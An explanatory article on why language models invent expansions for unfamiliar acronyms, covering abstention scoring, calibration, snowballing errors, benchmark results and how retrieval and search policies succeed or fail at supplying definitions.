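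They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

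However, the penalty alone would have favoured the safeguard. When each error lost a point but the question did not mention scoring, the safeguard still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule in the question also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still guessed too much. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

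The proposal has other limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering. The right penalty for an error also depends on what the answer is for. The researchers rank an invented acronym as less serious than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, but a wrong expansion in a hospital note could be serious too. A scheme with only right, wrong and abstain also has no category for a useful hedge, such as "possibly a skin inflammation caused by levamisole".

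Too strong a penalty would produce models that decline every question, which Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, says is not very useful either. IBM also quotes Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, on another remedy: penalising "I don't know" less than other errors during pretraining. He warns that this could have undesirable side effects.

Some developers have started to count errors against a model's score. In 2026, Anthropic used a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error, according to *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on a lecture by Kalai. This still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong.

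### What "confident" means

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to its words, the figure it states when asked how sure it is, or the assured tone of its prose. These three often don't match.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has no strong prediction for what BVI stands for. It gives "Boundary" a probability of 0.06 as the first word of the expansion, and gives every other word a lower one. Software that takes the most probable token writes "Boundary". The rest of the established phrase is then easy to predict, with a probability of 0.9 for "Value" and 0.95 for "Problem". The whole phrase has a probability of 0.06 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 5%. Yet the user reads "BVI stands for boundary value problem", the same sentence the model would have written if the phrase had a probability of 95%.

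A model predicts the tone of its answer separately from the expansion it gives. In training text, an admission of ignorance seldom follows "stands for", so the model can assign a very high probability to a plain statement while assigning almost equal probabilities to many possible expansions. The output contains the chosen words but not their probabilities.

Averaging the token probabilities would hide the problem. In the BVI example the average is 0.64, because two easily predicted words outweigh the one uncertain word. A low probability for the whole phrase isn't a reliable sign of doubt either, because the model may be dividing its probability among several ways of writing the same expansion.

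The tone of the PGGB answers reveals little about their accuracy. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" ChatGPT seemed more careful and noted that the letters can mean different things, but then called the expansion it had invented "one of the most common meanings". Mentioning other meanings makes it sound as though ChatGPT had compared them.

When a model says how confident it is, that statement is generated text, like the answer, and can be just as wrong. This sometimes happened in Aithal and colleagues' test.

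### Errors with high internal certainty

When a model chooses among expansions with nearly equal probabilities, repeating the question often exposes the fabrication, because different runs produce different expansions. Repetition is less likely to expose errors that have a high probability. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) combined tests of what a model knows with measures of its uncertainty, and found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. These errors occurred consistently across models and datasets, and existing methods of reducing hallucination had trouble with them.

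*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is. It cites evidence that a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, which would be hard to explain if the model lacked the fact.

The distinction probably applies to acronyms, although this is an inference. A model trained on no text containing PGGB may spread its probability over thousands of phrases. A model that has learned both meanings of "PT" may still write "physical therapy" with high probability in a passage about prothrombin time. Asking twice and comparing the answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, can catch the PGGB error but not the PT one. Aithal and colleagues' models tended to repeat their errors, so this check would probably miss many wrong expansions.

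#### Does later training make certainty less reliable?

GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. This is the best-known evidence that such training makes models overconfident, but it is old and concerns token probabilities. A model can abstain well even if its token probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Later training has also reduced some false statements, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but its effect can depend on the material. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

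The newer negative scores of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that the finished models guessed more than their accuracy justified. These scores don't show whether later training caused this, because the researchers did not test the same models before that training.

### Pressure from the question and from earlier words

The question "What does PGGB stand for?" presupposes that PGGB stands for something, and in ordinary text such a question is followed by an expansion. This is probably why Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated much more often when asked what a made-up term meant than when asked whether it existed. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains the effect through learned associations between stretches of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the input strengthens the association with the false output. In the paper's example, a mention of "Lion King" makes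 "Elton John" more likely. By the same reasoning, a user who repeats a wrong expansion in a conversation makes the model more likely to use it.

The model's own words have a similar effect. The model usually can't delete a word it has written, so after writing "Boundary" it completes the phrase and then explains it. An explanation that fits the wrong expansion is a more natural continuation than a sudden correction.

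Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that such explanations can include claims the model would otherwise reject. They wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of them. The researchers called this snowballing because an early error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. The models they tested are long out of date, and a reasoning model can now work through a problem before it commits to an answer.

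Snowballing still occurs in long answers from newer models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim:

RR = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

A ratio of 1 would mean that one error doesn't change the chance of another. The ratio rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. This could partly be because a model that knows nothing about a topic gets every claim wrong. But the ratio still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71, even among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

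They conclude that gaps in the model's knowledge of a topic do not explain the effect. But neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so a model that knows only half of a topic could produce runs of errors without one error causing the next. The ratio can also rise simply because larger models make fewer errors after a correct claim, so a higher ratio does not mean that they make more errors overall.

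For an acronym, the first wrong claim is usually the expansion. If the ratio also applies to acronyms, the explanation that follows is the least trustworthy part of the answer, even though its detail may persuade readers more than anything else in it.

### Whether reasoning helps

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain, even though reasoning gives it room to notice a doubt before it answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Of these, questions with false premises are the most similar to questions about a non-existent term. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

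*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that the signal to abstain is often present but too weak. This may be because developers train reasoning models on problems that have answers and reward them for finding those answers.

Results from longer conversations are more favourable to reasoning. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a 2026 test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more questions. Without web search, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 71.8%, compared with 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These are different versions, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better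 than its ordinary one. More reasoning also produced longer answers with more claims, which created more opportunities for error.

### Knowledge and abstention in the newest models

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that subtracts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them to be hard for leading models. The models have no search tools, and are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

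If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that always abstained would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch in November 2025.

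By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The April 2026 leaders in the table also come from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the others.

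| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | ≈37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | ≈46% | ≈20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | ≈24% | ≈73% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it answered more questions correctly, but it was no more likely to abstain on the rest. The table therefore does not support Money.it's conclusion from GPT-5.5's results that leading models are not improving, only becoming more confident when wrong. The same pattern appeared in late 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, whose index of 13 came mainly from its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

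Claude Fable 5.1 has a much better index than Opus 4.7, but when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one about twice as often. This may be partly because the questions Fable 5.1 misses are probably harder on average. GPT-6 Astra seems to abstain more than Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was at most 65% and its index was 44, so its hallucination rate was roughly 60% or less.

A much larger change may be under way. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for a Google model on a November version of the test, and calls it the lowest for any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. The result needs confirmation because it comes from a news report and the model is unreleased.

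A low rate alone is easy to achieve. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the September page, at 1%. OpenAI's article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

For someone with an unfamiliar acronym, the hallucination rate matters more than the index, because knowing more about law or medicine does not help a model expand an abbreviation that one company uses in its internal documents. The model can only abstain, guess or look the term up, and most of the leading models in the table still guess more often than they abstain.

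## How retrieval supplies a definition, and what decides whether the model searches

To look a term up, an assistant has to get a definition into the model's input before the model writes its answer. With web search, this takes five stages. Suppose a user pastes in a sentence about helicopter noise and asks what BVI means. The table follows that question through, with a made-up query and answer:

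| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The question, the pasted sentence and the developer's instructions | A request to search, or an answer from memory |
| Write a query | The same text | "BVI helicopter rotor noise" |
| Rank passages | The query and an index of web pages | A few pages or passages, best match first |
| Read the passages | The question and the passages, now together in the model's input | New probabilities for the next token |
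| Write and cite | Those probabilities, updated after each token | "BVI stands for blade vortex interaction", with a link to the source |

A search engine does the ranking, and the language model does the rest.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers, gives an example in which a model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model sends the query "claude shannon birth date", and the search service returns the title, address, age and content of each page it finds. The model then answers with a citation that includes up to 150 characters from the page. It can search several times before answering. If no page matches, the service returns an empty list, which would be a useful warning about a made-up term. In newer versions, the model can also write code to filter the results, so that only part of what the search finds reaches its input.

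A system can look up a definition in the document itself or a glossary, in a fixed collection of texts, or on the web. Web search is the newest of these three common designs.

### Looking in the document or a glossary

Programs that expand acronyms are older than chat assistants, and most used a fixed dictionary. *AcX* (Pereira, Casanova and colleagues, 2022) describes one that also uses context.

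AcX first checks whether the document defines the acronym. Simple rules take the words next to the acronym and keep the shortest phrase whose letters match, as in "blade vortex interaction (BVI)". On Wikipedia articles about computing, one such set of rules found two thirds of the expansions given in the articles, and 86% of the acronym–expansion pairs it extracted were correct. It took less than 0.06 seconds per document.

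If the document has no definition, AcX turns to a database built from other documents that do define their acronyms. It represents each document as a vector that reflects its words or topics. One way it compares two documents, with vectors a and b, is by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. AcX then takes the expansion from the most similar document. It should expand "PDF" to "probability distribution function" in a text on probability and to "portable document format" in one on publishing.

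AcX can choose the wrong expansion, but it is unlikely to invent one because its candidates come from phrases that people have written next to the acronym. It also looks up everything that looks like an acronym, however common the letters are, so no separate step determines whether to search.

This design suits terms the document defines and abbreviations a company lists in its glossary, even if no public page explains them. A glossary can also cover ordinary words with a special local meaning, such as "pool" in a protocol manual. But someone must have written the definition down, and choosing between several entries for the same acronym still requires context. Even people find this choice difficult. When pairs of volunteers expanded acronyms in the Wikipedia articles, their agreement score, where 1 means full agreement, was 0.68 for acronyms defined in the text but only 0.33 for the others.

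### Searching a fixed collection

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, for a design in which a language model answers with the help of passages from a document collection. They divided the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a vector d(z), and another turned the question x into a vector q(x). The system then scored each passage by how well the two vectors matched:

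P(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

It kept the few passages with the highest scores. A language model read the question with each of these passages in turn, and the system combined the results. In one version, the probability of an answer y was

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers the passages that the system kept.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a question about BVI retrieves a passage on rotor noise with a weight of 0.7 and one on differential equations with a weight of 0.3. If "blade vortex interaction" has a probability of 0.9 after the first passage and 0.05 after the second, its total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645. "Boundary value problem", with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.8, gets 0.254. The correct expansion scores higher because the rotor noise passage has the larger weight. Many current systems instead put all the passages into one input, so the model has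 to weigh them itself.

A model can still answer from memory when it is given documents. On one set of general questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it. Going beyond the documents helps with well-known facts, but it also means a model can add an invented expansion.

A fixed collection can cover any term that its documents explain, including a company's internal terms if the company indexes its own manuals. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the collection updates the information available to the system without retraining the model. Until someone replaces it, the collection lacks newer terms, so a system that uses Wikipedia from 2018 can't find a definition of "COVID".

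### Letting the model search the web

Web search covers new public terms much better, because a page published this morning may already be in the index. It can't reach a hospital's private list of abbreviations. The model also has to decide when to search, and Anthropic says Claude bases that decision on the prompt.

The simplest policy is to search every time, as the 2020 RAG system did, but this adds expense and delay and can make some answers worse. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable, and let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%.

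More than half of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight lost only about 2.5 percentage points on average.

Questions that leave out necessary context are the most similar to an ambiguous acronym. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. Without search, the models recognised only 27.7% of these questions as unanswerable, and with search only 22.0%. A search for "PT" would likewise return pages that define it, but the model could not learn from them which meaning the user had seen.

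When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini make more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions improved sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

### Searching when the model is unsure

Developers can reduce the number of searches by running one only when the model seems unsure. FLARE, a 2023 method by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues, has the model draft its next sentence and searches if any token has a probability below a set threshold. In the previous section's made-up example, the model wrote "Boundary" with a probability of 0.06, so a threshold of 0.4 would trigger a search. Self-RAG, also from 2023, trains the model to write a special marker when it needs documents.

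FLARE searches only when the model gives a token a low probability. If a model expands "PT" as "physical therapy" with a probability of 0.95 in a passage about blood clotting, where it means "prothrombin time", FLARE does not search.

Another approach is to ask the model whether it needs a tool, but its answer is unreliable. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) measures a model's actual need by comparing its performance without a tool to its performance when it must use one. The models' stated need did not match this measured need, and did not consistently predict whether they would use the tool. In Llama 3.2, stated need and tool use were unrelated.

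*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar problem. Models' yes-or-no statements about whether they needed a tool matched their actual need much less well than a probe of their internal activity did. Some models also replied that a tool was necessary and then did not use it, or replied that it was unnecessary and then used it. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma tended to claim to know even invented names. A search policy might therefore work better if it used the internal signal directly, but that signal can also be wrong when a familiar acronym has an unfamiliar meaning.

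### Learning when to search

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to decide whether to search. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Search-R1, in which the model reasons about a question and can write a search query at any point. The software adds the results to the input, and the model either searches again or answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

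This reward does not directly score the decision to search. A correct guess from memory receives the same reward as an answer copied from a page, and an unnecessary search does not reduce it. Training can therefore lead a model to search too much or too little. *SAAS* (2026) reports that a model trained this way quickly came to search by default, even for questions it could answer from memory. A fixed penalty for each search did not fix this, because what the model could answer unaided changed during training. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists "No Search" among the faults of such models, meaning that they answer from memory when the question needs outside information.

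Wu and colleagues measured both faults in Search-R1 and a similar system, R1-Searcher, each with 7 billion weights, using general questions that require several facts. To count needless searches, the researchers made each model answer the same intermediate questions from memory. Search-R1 could have answered correctly without searching in 27.7% of its search steps, and R1-Searcher in 20.2%. But such searches are not always wasted, since the model may have no reliable way to tell in advance that its answer is right.

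To find cases where a model should have searched but didn't, researchers checked what models wrote in steps without a search. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%. Some of these errors may be faulty reasoning that a search would not have prevented, so the figures probably overstate how often the models missed a needed search.

Wu and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer that used search counted only if the model gave every token in its search queries a probability above 0.4. A correct answer without a search still earned the full reward. In a model with 3 billion weights, this change reduced the error rate in steps without a search from 42.0% to 34.7%, and the share of needless searches from 21.1% to 19.9%. The improvement is modest, perhaps because the rule tests the model's confidence in its queries and not in what it recalls.

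Commercial models also fail to search when they need to. *Look It Up* (2025) let GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and others decide whether to search the web, up to twice per question. The researchers chose general questions whose answers appear in the first one or two results of an ordinary search. On one set of questions, GPT-5 was wrong in 7.6% of the answers it gave without searching, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 21.4%.

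Haiku's answers were no better when it searched. It was wrong 22.3% of the time after one search and 64.9% after two. Searching may not have caused these errors, because the models probably searched more for harder questions. But the figures show that Haiku's decision not to search was a weak sign that it knew the answer.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can also use written instructions to set when a model searches. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as "established facts, math, science fundamentals, or coding concepts".

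A question about an unfamiliar acronym can fit either description. The meaning of BVI is an established fact of engineering, but the model may not have learned it. To apply the right rule, the model would first have to detect whether it has learned the term.

A leaked set of Claude's instructions was stricter, listing timeless facts and fundamental concepts under "never search", according to PPC Land's *claude ai system prompt leak reveals search mechanisms*. That rule suits common terms, but taken literally it would also rule out searching for rare technical terms, because their meanings are usually stable too.

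Other versions encourage more searching. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) describes a change from searching only with the user's approval to searching immediately when necessary. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new instruction to use a tool, such as search, to resolve an ambiguity before asking the user about it. For an acronym this may be the wrong order, because the user often knows where the letters came from when that information isn't on the web. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial and unverified copy of the same instructions, warns the model not to skip a search just because it is confident, but this warning concerns facts about the present day.

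Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains published instructions for the Claude app, including a version from November 2026. Under these instructions, if Claude is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should say so and suggest turning on web search, which means the rule applies only when the model has doubts.

The prompt's rule on children's medicines applies no matter how sure the model is. When someone asks about a dose for a child, Claude should use web search, if available, to find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should not give a number from memory. The prompt has no comparable rule for unfamiliar acronyms or technical terms.

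These examples all come from Anthropic, which Willison notes was the only major developer to publish such prompts as of April 2026. He adds that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, which may contain further rules about searching. Anthropic advises users who want to be sure that Claude searches to write "Search the web" in their question.

### Confident errors that never reach the search

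If a model searches only when it is unsure, even a perfect search engine can't correct the errors it makes with confidence. Let s be the share of questions for which the model searches, e₀ its error rate on the questions it answers without searching, and e₁ its error rate after a search. Then

total error = (1 − s) × e₀ + s × e₁

In an invented example, a model gets 1,000 questions about technical terms. It is unsure about 300 of them and would get 180 of those wrong from memory, so its doubt is a fairly good guide. It is confident about the other 700 but would get 120 of those wrong, which brings the total to 300 wrong answers.

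The model searches for the 300 uncertain terms and still gets 30 of them (10%) wrong. It also gets 120 of the other 700 wrong, so its total error rate is 150/1,000, or 15%. Searching has halved the error rate, but four fifths of the remaining errors are on terms the model never looked up. Even if every search led to a correct answer, the total would only fall to 12%.

The table compares three policies for different error rates after a search, assuming that this rate is the same for every question:

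| Policy | 0% wrong after a search | 10% wrong after a search | 20% wrong after a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Search when unsure | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| Always search | 0% | 10% | 20% |

Searching for every question can increase the total number of errors, because a bad search result can replace a right answer with a wrong one. If 20% of searched answers are wrong, looking up the 700 confident answers would correct 96 errors and introduce 116 new ones. Searching for a group of questions reduces errors only if the error rate after a search is lower than the model's error rate on that group from memory.

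When searching reduces errors, it can do so cheaply. At Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, the 700 extra searches would cost $7, plus the cost of processing the results. With a 10% error rate after a search, they would prevent 50 errors, at about 14 cents each in search fees.

No study in this section measured what share of wrong acronym expansions are confident, though Aithal and colleagues' test showed that confident errors occur. Instead of relying on the model's confidence, a developer could follow AcX's approach and have the assistant look up every acronym that the conversation does not define. The assistant would then search for "MMM" in a hospital note even if the model was highly confident in an expansion.

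## Why a search can find the wrong meaning or none

A search engine can match a query to pages by shared words or by similar meaning. Acronyms cause trouble for both methods.

### Keyword search

BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search, gives a page points for each query word it contains. A word earns more points if few pages contain it. If an index has N pages and n of them contain the word, a common version of the formula gives the word this weight:

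weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose 100 pages in an index of a million contain "BVI" and 200,000 contain "stand". Keyword search then gives "BVI" a weight of about 9.2 and "stand" only 1.6, so pages with the acronym rise to the top. This helps with unusual strings, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, calls keyword search often the safer choice for identifiers and proper names.

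But BM25 matches terms without regard to their meaning. BVI is also the usual abbreviation for the British Virgin Islands, so a search for "BVI" alone would return pages about offshore companies along with any about rotors. Keyword search can also miss a page that gives only the full name. In *Evaluating Pretrained Transformer Models for Entity Linking in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2021), a BM25 system found nothing for "USSR". One system that compared meanings returned "Czechoslovakia", and another returned "Soviet Union".

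### Embedding search

Embedding search ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the query's, as Lewis and colleagues' system did. It can match "USSR" to "Soviet Union" if the embedding model has learned that they mean the same thing, but the model may not have learned to link a rare acronym to its expansion. A single vector, typically of 768 numbers, also has to represent the whole passage. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this compression keeps the general meaning but often blurs exact names and serial numbers.

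*Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What role does PCRF play in QoS control?" PCRF is a component of mobile networks, but the question doesn't explain the acronym, so the question's vector may lie far from the vectors of the passages that answer it.

Most measurements concern rare names, not acronyms. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) used questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" and checked whether any of the first 20 passages contained the answer. BM25 succeeded on 72.0% of the questions and an embedding model from 2020 on 49.7%. The embedding model did well with the most common names but got worse quickly as names became rarer. It succeeded on 25.4% of birthplace questions. Training it on birthplace questions about other people raised this to 73.9%, so rarity was not the only problem,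 and the model also had to learn what kind of passage answers such questions.

Keyword search also did better in a recent test on company documents. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), BM25 scored 82% to 83% and embedding search 67% to 70% when each returned ten results. BM25 stayed ahead when the researchers paraphrased the questions. But the test suits keyword search because its questions contain precise terms and its collection includes decoys that are close in meaning but factually wrong.

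### When the query contains the model's guess

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists expanding acronyms among the usual ways to do this. A correct expansion helps the search engine find pages that use the full name. But if the model invents an expansion, such as "boundary value problem" for BVI, the search engine returns real pages about differential equations.

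Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, measured how much such query rewriting depends on what the model knows. They compared three methods, in which the model adds keywords to the query, adds a passage that answers it (Query2doc), or rewords it. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, both now old, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the model could not answer it correctly from memory.

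The table shows how Query2doc with Llama changed the search results when Contriever was the embedding model. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Questions | Keyword search, unfamiliar | Keyword search, familiar | Embedding search, unfamiliar | Embedding search, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general) | +7.4 | +9.4 | −2.3 | +2.5 |
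| TriviaQA (general) | +3.2 | +3.9 | −1.9 | +0.3 |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | +1.6 | +1.1 | −10.0 | −1.9 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the added passage helped less or did more harm when the question was unfamiliar. Part of this gap may exist because the unfamiliar questions in MS MARCO and BioASQ started with higher scores, which had more room to fall. But the gap also appears for embedding search on TriviaQA, where the unfamiliar questions started with lower scores.

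In keyword searches on MS MARCO, adding keywords or a passage to the query helped with unfamiliar "how" questions but not with unfamiliar "what" and "who" questions. Abe and colleagues suggest that answers to "what" and "who" questions often contain proper nouns, which search engines weight heavily, so a wrong one harms the search more. "What does PGGB stand for?" is a question of this kind. Rewording the question was less risky, probably because it requires less knowledge of the answer.

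The tests on ambiguous questions used three other collections. The closest to acronyms is AmbigDocs, in which several people or things share a name. For names with at least four meanings, expanding the search with an added passage cut the share of relevant pages in Contriever's first 100 results from 73% to 47%. For names with two or three meanings, the share fell from 89% to 72%. The share hardly changed with keyword search. Expansion generally did not harm searches for a name's most popular meaning, but it worked less well for rarer ones. The result was weaker in AmbigQA, where most of the ambiguity comes from something other than a shared name.

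Rewording a query can also make a search worse. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a small model reword queries for embedding search. It turned a personal finance question about "taking over payments" into one about "e-commerce platforms", and the relevant page dropped out of the first ten results. Across a set of finance questions, rewording lowered the search score by 9.0%. On questions about COVID-19 it raised the score by 5.1%, though this gain is uncertain because there were only 50 questions. In those questions, the model replaced names such as "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the term most of the documents use. Rewriting an acronym therefore helps if the right pages contain the new words.

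### Searching with an invented answer

A method called HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, relies on the model's guess most directly. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, have a model write one or more passages that answer the question, and then search for real passages with similar vectors. If the invented passages are d₁ to d_N, q is the question and f turns text into a vector, the search uses the average

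v = (f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

The method works because even an invented answer usually resembles the right page more than a short question does. On one set of web searches, it raised Contriever's score from 44.5 to 61.3, compared with 50.6 for BM25. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the invented passages may contain false details, but expect the conversion to a vector to filter these out.

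Averaging the vectors seems unlikely to work for a wrong acronym expansion, because the expansion determines the topic of the whole passage. If a model writes eight passages about boundary value problems, eight of the nine vectors in the average come from the wrong subject. The method also assumes the question has only one meaning. If half the passages were about rotors and half about mathematics, the average could lie between the two subjects and close to neither.

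Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, counted the terms that query-expansion methods added but no relevant document supports. HyDE added an average of 57 such terms per query and Query2doc 28, about two thirds of everything they added. An unsupported term may still be correct. Their method keeps mainly terms that also appear in the results of an ordinary first search. It added fewer than five unsupported terms per query, with little change in the quality of the results. For an acronym, though, the filter depends on the first search finding the right meaning. If "BVI" brings back pages about the British Virgin Islands when the user meant something else, words about the islands pass the filter.

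### One acronym, two searches

*Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that RAG can stand for "retrieval augmented generation" in work on language models or "recombination-activating gene" in genetics. The RAG genes help the body produce many different antibodies.

Suppose a student who is reading an immunology handout asks an assistant "What does RAG do?" and doesn't mention the handout. The assistant could write either of these queries, with results like the following (the example is invented):

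| Query | Pages returned | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "retrieval augmented generation how it works" | Guides to connecting language models to document collections | RAG fetches documents for a language model to read |
| "recombination activating gene function" | Pages on antibodies and inherited immune disorders | RAG cuts DNA so that immune cells can make varied antibodies |

The first query is probably more likely, since the computing sense is common in recent text. It gives the student a wrong answer with accurate sources. The pages all give RAG the same meaning only because the query already contained it, so their agreement is not evidence that the student needs that meaning.

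Searching for "RAG" alone avoids this bias but may still miss the gene. Suppose 1,000 pages contain the acronym, 950 about language models and 50 about the gene, and their ranking doesn't depend on the topic. The first ten results would all be about language models about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Searching for "RAG immunology" would fix the problem, but the assistant can add "immunology" only if it knows what the student is reading.

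### What an empty result means

A keyword search for an exact string returns nothing if no page in the index contains it. An embedding search returns the closest passages, however distant they are, unless the developer sets a minimum similarity. It will return passages even for "entermolecule chemistry", probably ones about chemistry.

Even when a search returns nothing, the term may exist. It may be too new for the index, or the user may have misspelt it. It may also come from another language. A small English collection might not contain OTAN, for example, the French abbreviation for NATO. Many other terms are private. In *X-SYNTH* (2026), a salesperson receives an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO". FZ stands for "Formal Zone", the company's term for filing a new business opportunity, and a public page is unlikely to explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it did not know either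 abbreviation, but wrongly concluded that there was no new opportunity to file. A web search might have made things worse, because other meanings of "FZ" would fill the results.

Sometimes the right page is in the index but uses different words from the query. Software security flaws have standard reference numbers called CVE identifiers. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) matched 159 software release notes to such flaws and found that none contained the identifier, so a search for that exact string would have missed them all. Embedding search also failed on 87% of the queries.

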